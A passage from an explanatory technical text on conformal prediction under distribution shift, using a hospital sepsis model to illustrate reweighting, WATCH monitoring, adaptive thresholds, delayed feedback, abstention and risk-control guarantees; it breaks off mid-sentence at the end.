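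For example, suppose the classifier gives older patients a weight of 2 instead of 3. The weighted reference set is then half young and half old, while 60% of new patients are old. The distance between the two groups is 0.1, so the hospital can guarantee only 85% coverage instead of 95%. Actual coverage would be about 94%, but the guarantee is lower because it has to allow for much worse cases.

The hospital doesn't know this distance, but a second classifier can help estimate it. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on missing data, proposes such a check. If the weights are good, the classifier cannot distinguish the weighted population from the real one, and its error rate is close to 50%. The best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − distance)/2, so an error rate of 45% corresponds to a distance of 0.1. However, a weak classifier can have an error rate close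 to 50% even when the weights are bad.

Very large weights are hard to estimate and can dominate the threshold. Engineers can cap them, but this changes the population that the weights describe. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) estimates the average amount of weight removed and adds it to the target coverage, plus a margin for sampling error. If one reference patient in 1,000 has a weight of 30 and the cap is 10, the average reduction is 20/1,000, so the hospital would raise its target from 95% to 97% before adding the margin. This correction doesn't protect against a classifier whose form cannot represent the true ratio.

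### Shifts that weights cannot repair

Reweighting can make a rare kind of patient count more only if the reference data includes some of those patients. If a hospital for adults opens a children's ward, no weighting of adult records shows how often the model is wrong for children. The true density ratio for a child is infinite, so a correct calculation puts both answers in every child's prediction set, which is safe but uninformative. An estimated ratio may be less safe, because a logistic regression trained mainly on a shift towards older adults could treat children like very young adults and give them a small weight.

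A similar problem can occur when the reference data contain very few patients like the new ones. If ten patients hold nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is about ten, fewer than the 19 cases needed for a finite threshold at 95%. This is more likely with more measurements per patient, because they give the classifier more ways to separate old patients from new ones. It is a particular problem for embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language models use to represent text.

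The method fails under concept shift even when the weights are correct. With the new strain that is severe in children, the density ratio is still 1 for everyone, so the weighted threshold is the same as the old one, which is now wrong.

A change in what the measurements mean can be worse. Suppose a new laboratory analyser reads 30% too high. Because high readings are now more common, the classifier gives more weight to reference patients who had high readings because they were very ill. The new patients with those readings are less ill, so the hospital would base its threshold on the wrong patients. The hospital should correct the readings instead of reweighting.

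### A bound for any kind of shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights without estimating a density ratio or assuming covariate shift. The hospital chooses the weights in advance, for example by giving recent patients more weight. If each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1, the loss of coverage is at most

(sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

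where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with patient i and the new patient swapped. If patients are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that the two patients came from. With equal weights, this gives the bound that guaranteed only about 16% coverage after the care-home contract.

The bound is more useful for slow drift. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day, and each day's patients get 90% of the weight of the next day's. Coverage then falls by at most 2 × 0.001/(1 − 0.9), or 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, coverage falls by at most the share of weight on patients from before the change, which is about 35% after ten days and 4% after 30.

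Barber and colleagues tested such weights by predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, below the 90% target. Giving each observation 99% of the weight of the next one raised coverage to 89.0% but made the intervals about 7% wider. Also using the weights to fit the prediction model gave 89.3% coverage and narrower intervals than the ordinary method.

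In addition, weights chosen in advance do not reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, though they do reduce the effective sample size. A wrongly estimated density ratio can reduce coverage even in that case.

However, the bound is hard to evaluate because the hospital would have to know how far apart the old and new distributions are, including any difference in how outcomes depend on inputs. Barber and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the scores, which is much easier than comparing whole records, but calculating the new scores still requires new outcomes. Estimates of the distance are also biased upwards. If the hospital sorted the scores of 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients into 20 equally common ranges, the measured distance would average about 0.08 even if nothing had changed, and the bound would then subtract about 16 points of coverage.

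Barber and colleagues therefore recommend choosing weights from general knowledge, such as an expectation that drift will be gradual. The bound explains why those weights should help, but the hospital can rarely use it to calculate a number to display.

### How WATCH combines reweighting and monitoring

A hospital that reweights its data also needs to find out whether the weights are good enough. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, tests this with two wealth processes:

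1. An ordinary conformal test martingale monitors only the inputs. It scores each patient by the distance to similar patients, so it needs no outcomes.
2. When its wealth reaches a chosen level, WATCH fixes the reference set and starts to reweight it. A classifier estimates the density ratio and learns from each new patient.
3. A second martingale uses scores that depend on the outcomes. It starts with equal weights, then switches to the estimated ones when reweighting begins.

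The second martingale bets on weighted p-values. If no scores are tied, the p-value of a new patient is

(weight of the reference patients with larger scores + u × the new patient's weight) / (total weight, including the new patient's),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Take an older patient who scores 0.80, with 4 younger and 16 older reference patients scoring higher. The unweighted p-value is about 0.02. The weighted one is about 0.05, because such a score is less surprising in the older population.

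If the weights are correct and outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way, the weighted p-values are uniform and the bets are fair. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that at least one of these conditions is false. The two signals together suggest a cause.

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct | More young adults |
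| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift, which they do not correct | Patients much older than any in the reference data |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift | A strain that is especially severe in children |

These diagnoses can be wrong. The faulty analyser changes both the inputs and their meaning, so it could trigger both signals and look like an extreme covariate shift. If the input martingale misses a real covariate shift, the alarm appears to come from a concept shift.

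Whether a shift counts as extreme also depends on the classifier. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, WATCH raised an alarm when it used a logistic regression, which could not represent the shift, but adapted to the same shift without an alarm when it used a neural network. A shift can also look harmful at first because the classifier has seen too few new cases.

Prediction sets that contain every possible answer have perfect coverage, so a test of coverage alone would not detect that the weights had failed. WATCH lowers the p-values in these cases so that the alarm comes sooner.

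### Results on real data

Prinster and colleagues used real data sets but created the shifts themselves. In a survey of medical spending, they made later respondents younger and better educated. Coverage stayed at or above the 90% target, so no alarm was necessary. The ordinary martingale raised one anyway, while WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals and stayed below the alarm level. Results were similar on data sets of bicycle hire and superconductor properties.

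They then created concept shifts by changing the outcomes. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH detected the shift more than three times as fast as the risk test, but no faster than the ordinary martingale, so reweighting did not cause the advantage. The comparison is also uneven, because the risk test responds only to evidence that the miss rate has increased, whereas a martingale can react to other changes in the scores. The gap was much smaller when the methods instead guaranteed an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 observations to detect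 the shift on the three data sets, and the corresponding risk monitor needed 111, 154 and 193.

Reweighting helped more clearly on images with artificial corruptions. Under mild corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale but missed slightly more of the changes that warranted an alarm. Under the most severe corruption of one collection of photographs, it missed fewer changes and reduced the average delay from 170 to 130 images. These results may be optimistic because Prinster and colleagues improved the weights by mixing some corrupted test images into the clean validation data, which a hospital could not do before a shift had happened.

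### A missing assumption

The false-alarm guarantee for WATCH requires the p-values to be independent, so that earlier ones do not help predict the next. In early versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that this was true for any data distribution if the weights were correct. In the fifth version, they explain that the claim was false and add an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that a new data point may depend on which values came before it but not on their order.

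Their counterexample has three coin tosses. The first two are fair. If they differ, the third always repeats the second. If they match, the third is fair. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the second helps predict the third. A gambler who bets on the third p-value only when the second is below 0.5 gains 8.3% on average each time, even though the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

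Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to review the theory. They say the gap does not affect their experiments or practical claims, because their model of covariate shift treats observations as independent, which implies bag sufficiency. In a hospital, the assumption could fail during an outbreak if patients tend to resemble the person admitted just before them.

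Another gap between the theorem and the practical algorithm remains even when patients are independent. After reweighting begins, WATCH compares every new patient with the same fixed reference set, so errors in that set affect all the p-values. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then applies directly only to the first patient. Extending it to later patients requires either a fresh reference set for each one or a set so large that its scores match the true distribution exactly.

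Reweighting worsens the problem that Shaer and colleagues solve with their tax. It reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 308, so a gambler who exploited the errors of a typical reference set could reach a wealth of 20 within about 1,850 patients instead of 6,000. WATCH's bets are less aggressive than the best possible ones, so a false alarm would probably take longer.

The hospital should therefore use the weights mainly as a temporary measure. Once it has outcomes for 1,000 patients from the new population, it can compute an ordinary threshold from them and stop reweighting, provided the population has stopped changing.

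## Adjusting thresholds as outcomes arrive

If the population keeps changing, the hospital can adjust the threshold a little after every outcome instead of recomputing it once. The hospital doesn't need to know what kind of shift is happening, so this approach also works for concept shifts, which reweighting cannot correct. But it requires a steady supply of outcomes, and it guarantees only the long-run error rate.

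### Adaptive conformal inference

Most methods of this kind build on adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Instead of always using the target error rate α to choose the threshold, the adaptive method uses a working level α_t, which changes after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size.

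Suppose our hospital has a 90% coverage target and uses γ = 0.005, as Gibbs and Candès did in their experiments. A miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which raises the threshold and makes the next set larger. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if the set misses for one patient in ten. The level can also fall below 0, where the set contains every possible answer, or rise above 1, where it contains none.

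### The long-run bound

The proof takes only a few lines. When the level is below 0, the set cannot miss, so the next change is upwards. When the level is above 1, the set must miss, so the next change is downwards. Each change is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T changes gives

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and therefore

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

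Because the level stays in its range, the error rate is always within

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. The argument doesn't involve probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary has chosen.

With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005 × T). That is 0.181 after 1,000 outcomes, and it reaches 0.01 only after about 18,100, or 18 days of patients. The 0.9 in this bound applies only to having too few misses. The limit on too many misses is tighter, because they push the level down, and it can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005. The excess of misses is therefore at most 0.105/(0.005 × T), which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1 point after 2,100.

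### What the guarantee leaves open

The useless rule that gives nine patients both answers and the tenth neither also meets this guarantee, and the adaptive method can end up behaving the same way. Suppose a fault gives every new patient's true outcome a higher score than any in the reference set. Every set then misses as long as the level is above 0. After 23 misses in a row, the level falls below 0 and the sets contain both answers. After about nine hits, the level rises above 0 and the next set misses. This cycle then repeats, so long-run coverage is 90%.

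Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, report a similar criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the level might swing between too high and too low without settling near the right value, so that coverage is correct only because the errors cancel. Gibbs and Candès recommend continually updating both the model and the reference scores. This would also end the cycle in this example, because the new, higher scores would enter the reference set.

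Misses can also cluster in time. If the sets miss for 27% of patients on one bad day and 9% on the other 17 days, the average over the 18 days is still 10%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst error over any window of 100 or 250 consecutive outcomes. A hospital that does this should compare the result with simulated coin tosses, because the worst of many short windows looks bad by chance alone.

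As with any average guarantee, the misses can also fall mostly on one group. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, measured this in predictions of daily sales for individual shop items. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.4% of outcomes overall but only 57.9% for the worst-covered tenth of items. Giving each item its own adaptive level raised that 57.9% to 82.7%. Our hospital could run a separate level for patients aged 70 or older, but with 200 such patients a day, the two-sided bound would take about 90 days instead of 18 to reach one percentage point.

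### Choosing the step size

A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes coverage less steady when there is none. With a large reference set and stable patients, the standard deviation of the level around its target is about

√(γα(1 − α)/2).

At a 90% target, this is 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 points for γ = 0.05.

If a shift doubles the miss rate at every level, the hospital needs a level of 5% to get 10% misses. On average, the excess miss rate then halves after about 69 outcomes with the smaller step and seven with the larger one.

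The best compromise depends on how fast the ideal level moves. A formula in El Halabi and Brandt gives

γ = √(2 × average change in the ideal level per outcome).

By this formula, γ = 0.005 suits a stream whose ideal level moves by about 0.0000125 per outcome, or 0.0125 a day at our hospital if the level moves steadily in one direction. The formula is only a rough guide, because it minimises an upper bound under simplifying assumptions and the hospital doesn't know the rate of change.

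A fixed step size can still work well. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* tested γ = 0.005 on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate, using a model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. Coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. Keeping the level fixed did much worse and failed to cover fluctuations in the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The four stocks in the main comparison were chosen from 12 because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

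Gibbs and Candès later removed the need to choose one step size. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs eight copies of the update with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. Once an outcome is known, DtACI finds β, the highest level at which the set would still have contained it. It then scores every copy by applying the pinball loss to the gap between the copy's level and β. Each adaptive update is a gradient step that reduces this loss. Suppose β is 0.04 and the target error rate is 10%. A copy at level 0.02 has a loss of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, while a copy at 0.10, whose set would have missed the outcome, has a loss of 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. With the recommended settings, DtACI multiplies the first copy's weight by about 0.99 and the second's by about 0.86. It then redistributes a thousandth of the total weight equally, so a step size that did badly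 in the past can regain weight. The next patient's level is the weighted average of the copies' levels.

In simulations, DtACI did better than an earlier method, AgACI, when the size of the shifts varied. AgACI gives all past performance similar weight, so it was slow to increase its step size when the shifts grew and did not reduce it when they shrank. DtACI was slightly worse on stable data because its step size cannot reach zero.

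DtACI's main guarantee limits its average loss over any period of a chosen length, such as 500 outcomes. Gibbs and Candès prove exact long-run coverage only if two of its settings shrink to zero. They advise against this in most situations because it would slow the response to new shifts. With fixed settings, the long-run error rate can differ slightly from the target, but the difference was too small to matter in their examples.

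### Steps that shrink

If the patients are stable, the hospital would prefer a threshold that settles. It can get one by reducing the step size over time. This version usually moves the score threshold q directly instead of the level:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

Gui and colleagues describe the step sizes η_t = c/t^(1 − b), where c is a positive constant and b is between 0 and 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the error rate after T outcomes is within

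((1 + c)/c) × T^(−b)

of the target on any sequence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, b is below one half and the scores meet mild conditions, the threshold also converges to its ideal value.

With c = 1 and b = 0.4, the step size after 100,000 patients is 0.001, and the long-run bound is 2 percentage points. A constant step of 0.05 would give a much tighter bound, but the threshold would never settle. The smaller steps, however, adapt slowly to a late shift. If the miss rate suddenly rises from 10% to 20% and the threshold has to rise by 0.1 to correct it, the correction takes at least 1,000 patients with a step of 0.001, compared with at least 20 with a step of 0.05. The hospital could reset the steps when its stream monitor raises an alarm, but that would also restart the bound.

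On stable data, shrinking steps also accumulate coverage errors faster than split conformal prediction. Gui and colleagues show that the total error grows in proportion to T^((1 + b)/2), compared with √T for split conformal prediction. At b = 0.4 and T = 100,000 patients, the first is ten times the second, ignoring constants. For b up to one half, they avoid this faster growth by using the ordinary conformal threshold and overriding it only when necessary to keep the number of misses within the promised limit. However, their rule gives all past scores equal weight, so it would probably react slowly to a shift.

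Other researchers treat the update as a control problem. Industrial oven controllers often combine the latest error, the accumulated past errors and the direction the error is moving. Conformal PID, which El Halabi and Brandt list among the extensions of adaptive conformal inference, applies this idea to prediction sets. Using more past errors doesn't always help. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* replaced the latest error with a weighted average of all errors so far, and the level became smoother but otherwise hardly changed. Predicting errors may be more useful when they follow a pattern. El Halabi and Brandt describe a method by Wang and Hyndman that predicts part of the next forecast error from earlier ones and includes the prediction in the update.

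### Losses other than misses

A set either misses or doesn't, but some errors are partial. A model that outlines tumours on medical images might include 80% of a tumour's pixels. Rolling risk control replaces the miss indicator with a loss L_t between 0 and 1, here the missing share of 0.2:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η(L_t − α).

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, state that the guarantee requires the largest possible set to have a loss of 0 and the empty set to have a loss of 1. The same proof then works, because a threshold that goes too far in either direction produces a loss that moves it back. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a loss of 0.2 raises the threshold by 0.005, so the next outline includes slightly more pixels.

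This guarantee also covers only the average loss. Outlines that miss a tenth of every tumour have the same average loss as outlines that miss one tumour in ten completely, though missing a whole tumour is probably much worse for patients. If the hospital wants to avoid complete misses, it can choose a loss that rises faster as the missed share grows.

### Correcting old scores

All these methods change the threshold, but they usually don't update the old scores. If the model is also learning from new data, this can make the prediction sets too large after a shift. The model makes large errors until it adapts, and those errors stay in the reference window even after the model has improved.

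Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recalculate every score in the window whenever a new outcome arrives. For each past case, they work out what the current model would have predicted if that case had been absent from its training data. Refitting the model once per case would be slow, but for some kinds of regression there is a shortcut:

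error without case i = (error with case i) / (1 − S_i),

where S_i measures how strongly the model's prediction for case i depends on that case's own outcome. For their main regression method, the shortcuts reduce the work per outcome from the order of n⁴ to n², where n is the number of cases in the window.

The table shows results from simulations with 1,000 observations, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the first 250. The coverage target was 90%, and every method used the ordinary adaptive update.

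| Method | Coverage, linear relationship | Interval width | Coverage, curved relationship | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective adjustment | 90.5% | 2.89 | 90.3% | 2.13 |
| Same regression, old scores kept | 95.5% | 4.13 | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Adaptive rules | 95.8% | 3.86 | 91.6% | 2.75 |
| Online forest | 92.5% | 5.29 | 93.2% | 2.54 |
| Incremental tree | 91.4% | 6.27 | 91.5% | 2.81 |

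The first two rows use the same regression, so the retrospective adjustment accounts for the difference between them. It made the intervals 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the curved one. Coverage remained between 90.1% and 91.3% when Jun and Ohn combined the adjustment with four other update rules, including DtACI. On real data about crime, electricity prices and a share price, coverage stayed nearly constant through shifts that made the older methods' coverage drop sharply.

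The method works only with models that predict numbers and allow the shortcut, so our hospital couldn't apply it directly to the sepsis model. The choice of window size also matters a great deal. The paper's rule for extreme levels appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the rule returns an empty set when the level is below 0 and every answer when it is above 1. An empty set always misses the true answer, which would lower the level further, so the long-run guarantee requires the opposite rule.

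### Outcomes that arrive late

Our hospital learns each outcome at least a day late, so a large step makes the threshold overshoot. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, the step is 0.05 and the miss rate is 20% instead of 10%. Over the next day, outcomes arrive for 1,000 patients who received predictions at the old threshold, and they raise it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5. No score can exceed 1, and the threshold passes 1 after about 60 outcomes. Nearly every patient then gets both answers for almost two days, until enough hits have brought the threshold down. With a step of 0.0005, the same outcomes would raise the threshold by only 0.05.

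The long-run guarantee survives the delay. Wang and Simeone show that if every outcome arrives within d patients, the average loss is within

1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

of its target, for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the longest delay is two days, or 2,000 patients. After 100,000 patients, the bound is 2.0 percentage points with a step of 0.05 and 4.0 points with a step of 0.0005. A step 100 times smaller therefore only doubles the bound, which seems a good trade for avoiding the overshoot.

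El Halabi and Brandt analyse a different update, in which each level depends on the level from exactly one delay earlier. A delay of five outcomes divides the stream among five interleaved copies of the adaptive method. One copy handles outcomes 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the next handles 2, 7, 12. Each copy learns separately, so the bound grows in proportion to the delay. This may be acceptable for forecasts a few steps ahead, but our hospital would have 1,000 copies, each learning from one patient a day. The two-sided bound would take nearly 50 years to reach one percentage point. The hospital should use a single shared threshold instead.

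How much a delay hurts also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A one-day delay is short compared with a month-long outbreak, but an hour-long instrument fault is over before the first affected outcome arrives. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors were correlated over time, but less well when only the size of the errors varied or the process switched between states.

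A hospital may also be unable to follow every patient until the outcome is known. Wang and Simeone propose following a random selection of patients and weighting each observed outcome by one over its chance of selection. Suppose staff can follow at most 100 patients at a time, and the hospital selects each new patient with a probability of 3.3%. With a step of 0.0005, the bound after 100,000 patients is about 5.1 percentage points, compared with 4.0 if staff followed all 2,000 pending patients. But each observed outcome moves the threshold 30 times as far, so coverage will be less steady.

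### Outcomes that never arrive

Random selection matters because misses that nobody observes don't appear in the data. Suppose the hospital learns the outcomes of 80% of its patients, and the sets missed for 10% of these. The overall miss rate could then be anywhere from 8%, if the sets were right for everyone else, to 28%, if they were wrong for everyone else. Tu and Giesecke prove that the observed data cannot narrow this range without an assumption about which outcomes go missing.

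If the missing outcomes are a random sample, the miss rate is the same among observed and unobserved patients, and the guarantee extends to both. The bound depends on the number of observed outcomes, so if doctors review one patient in ten, the hospital needs about ten times as many patients to reach the same bound. The outcomes would not be missing at random if the hospital had transferred most of the missing patients elsewhere because they were very ill.

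When outcomes are scarce, scores from similar cases can help set the threshold. Tu and Giesecke calculate each unit's threshold from the current scores of other units, such as other shop items, and give more weight to those with a similar history. An adaptive level then corrects the threshold whenever the unit's own outcome becomes known. With one outcome in five observed, coverage for the worst-covered tenth of items was 84.7%, compared with 69.7% for the similarity weights alone and 82.7% for the adaptive level alone. Hospitals could use the same approach if they shared their scores promptly.

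Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, a problem that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies. The adaptive update makes the recorded miss rate approach its target, even if the true rate does not. If the hospital wrongly records a fifth of all misses as hits, for example because nobody ordered the necessary tests, a recorded rate of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%.

In the most difficult case, the hospital never learns whether any of its predictions were right, perhaps because it investigates outcomes only for patients it refers to a doctor instead of the model. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that withholds predictions at random and asks for the true answer when it does. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed, so the method can favour thresholds that keep the prediction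 sets small without leaving out the true answer too often.

For 100,000 patients, the method withholds about 2.2% of predictions, or 22 a day, and counts them as misses when it calculates coverage. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound that, with 100 candidate thresholds, limits the shortfall in expected coverage to about 11 percentage points below a level that the hospital sets in advance, or about 5 points for a million patients. The theory compares the method with the best single threshold for the whole period, so it doesn't guarantee a quick response to a shift. It also assumes that outcomes don't depend on the predictions, which is doubtful if doctors treat patients differently after an alert.

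## Abstaining and handing cases to a fallback

A prediction set that contains both answers doesn't help a nurse decide what to do, so a doctor has to examine the patient. Selective prediction builds this handover into the system. The model answers when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, and the case goes to a fallback such as a doctor, a simpler rule or, for a driverless car, a controlled stop. The hospital has to limit the errors among the model's answers and make sure the fallback can handle the remaining cases.

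### Two error rates

Suppose our hospital adopts a newer model that answers "sepsis" or "no sepsis" and uses the larger of the two predicted probabilities as its confidence. If it answered for all 999 reference patients, it would be wrong for 28. Nine of these errors are among the 20 patients for whom its confidence is below 0.60. If it abstains below 0.60, it answers for the other 979 patients and is wrong for 19.

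The model answers for 979 of 999 patients and is wrong for 19 of them. The error rate among answered cases (19/979) and the rate of cases that are both answered and wrong (19/999) are both about 1.9% because the model answers for nearly everyone. If it answered for only 100 patients and was wrong for 19 of them, the error rate among answered cases would be 19%, but the rate of cases that are both answered and wrong would still be 1.9%.

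In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) call the error rate among answered cases the selective deployment risk, and the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly the marginal deployment risk. They recommend the marginal rate when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and the selective rate when the model should answer only low-risk cases. A doctor who has to rely on each answer will probably care more about the selective rate.

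The marginal rate is easier to control than the selective rate because raising the threshold never adds wrong answers. But raising it can increase the selective rate. If two of 100 answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes ten correct ones, the selective rate rises from 2% to 2.2%.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise split conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never increases as the threshold rises. The hospital uses the lowest threshold at which

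(total loss on the n reference cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention, so B is 1. With 999 reference patients and a limit of 2%, the model may answer wrongly for at most 19 of them, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. The threshold of 0.60 just meets this condition.

To see why the rule works, suppose the hospital already knew the new patient's outcome and chose the lowest threshold that left at most 20 wrong answers among all 1,000 patients. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance of a wrong answer for this patient is at most 20/1,000, or 2%. The actual rule counts the new patient as a wrong answer, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold cannot add a wrong answer, so the limit still holds. If the confidence scores are continuous and some abstention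 is necessary, the average rate of wrong answers is also at least 1.8%, which is close to the 2% limit.

Because sepsis is rare, the hospital could also apply the same rule to missed cases alone, with a limit of 0.5%. The model could then miss at most four cases, since (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005.

The last step of the proof fails for the selective rate. For losses that can rise with the threshold, the rule's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a weaker guarantee holds if leaving out one patient barely moves the threshold. Let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which leaving out any one patient moves it. If the hospital picks the lowest threshold that meets a modified loss for the selective rate, the error rate among answered cases is at most

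α + 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

for limits below 50%. If K averages 2, the hospital can promise 2.4% instead of 2%. If the observed error rate stays close to 2% over a wide range of thresholds, K can be much larger. At an average of 50, the bound is nearly 12%. The hospital can estimate the average of K by resampling its reference data, but the bound is then only approximate.

Bai and Jin avoid this problem by giving each new patient an e-value E, a non-negative number calculated so that the expected value of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. The hospital then runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on a batch of m patients, using 1/E as the p-value, and the model answers only for the k patients the procedure selects. Each selected patient has an e-value of at least m/(αk), so the L/k that each adds to the batch's error rate is at most α × L × E/m. Since L × E is at most 1 on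 average for each of the m patients, the expected error rate is at most α.

### Learn then Test

Like average coverage, conformal risk control doesn't protect the hospital from an unlucky reference set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, instead keep the rate below α for at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets. One version of their method has three steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
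2. For each threshold, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its error rate is above α.
3. Go down the list while the p-values are at most δ, and stop at the first one that is larger. Use the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the strictest unsafe one on the list. The chance of that is at most δ, however long the list is.

For a yes-or-no loss, the p-value can be the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true error rate were exactly α. With 999 patients and a 2% limit, this probability is 3.8% for 12 wrong answers and 6.5% for 13. At δ = 5%, the model may therefore answer wrongly for at most 12 reference patients, instead of 19. If the model is wrong for seven of the 20 patients with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.70, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 reduces the wrong answers from 19 to 12.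 The stronger guarantee then doubles the number of abstentions from 20 to 40.

Learn then Test also works for losses that can rise with the threshold, so it can control the error rate among answered cases. At a threshold of 0.70, the model is wrong for 12 of the 959 patients it answers for. The p-value for this error rate is 5.4%, so the hospital would need a slightly higher threshold. The method requires independent draws from one distribution, and it may find no acceptable threshold.

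### Abstention after a shift

Both guarantees apply only to the population that produced the reference data. Suppose that at the threshold of 0.60, 6 of the 19 wrong answers and 4 of the 20 abstentions are for patients under 70, and the rest are for older patients. After the care-home contract, there are half as many younger patients and three times as many older ones. The model now answers wrongly for 3 + 39 = 42 patients a day, more than twice the limit, and abstains for 2 + 48 = 50.

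The stricter threshold from Learn then Test provides some margin, but not enough. If its 12 wrong answers are for four younger and eight older patients, the rate rises to 2.6%, above the 2% limit. The 95% confidence doesn't cover this change, because it accounts only for chance in which reference patients were drawn from the old population. If only the inputs have changed, the hospital can reweight the reference data. If it has to start again with new outcomes, conformal risk control needs at least 49 cases for a 2% limit and Learn then Test needs at least 149. These minimums are enough only if the model answers none of the cases wrongly.

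*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests Learn then Test under shift on systems that detect cars with laser scanners. Four separately trained networks examine each scan, and the system rejects a detection when their outputs indicate too much uncertainty. Patel and Jung chose thresholds under one condition, used them unchanged under another, and tested whether the average share of accepted detections that were wrong stayed within a limit.

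When Patel and Jung set a 1% limit, the thresholds clearly failed in all five random splits of the data only after being moved between detectors trained on different data sets. After some changes in distance, they failed in one or three of the five splits. In rain, they clearly failed only at looser limits, such as 10%. But the thresholds that met the 1% limit after a shift accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and one accepted almost none. A scan with no accepted detections counts as error-free, so a system can meet the limit by rejecting nearly everything. For a driverless car, each rejected correct detection is a real vehicle that isn't passed to the route-planning software.

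The results in rain also show that the error rate at a fixed threshold can rise even when the score still ranks cases well. One uncertainty score separated correct from wrong detections slightly better in rain than in clear weather (AUROC 0.856 versus 0.844). But at the same threshold, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%, partly because wrong detections were more common in rain overall.

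These results treat every scan as independent, although successive scans show the same cars half a second apart. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only five of 240 tests gave a clear result. Showing that a 1% limit holds would take at least 368 recordings with no wrong detections, and their larger data set had 67 for testing.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose the hospital's doctors can review 40 cases a day. With a threshold of 0.60, they normally receive 20. Then a viral outbreak brings in many feverish patients whose records are compatible with both answers, and the model abstains for 150 patients a day. The doctors leave 110 cases unread on the first day and have a backlog of 770 after a week. Any records flagged by an outlier test add to this work.

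The error guarantee doesn't reflect this problem. An abstention has a loss of zero even if the patient develops sepsis while waiting for a doctor. The guarantee also ignores the doctors' own mistakes, which are likely to become more common as they work faster. The hospital has three main choices:

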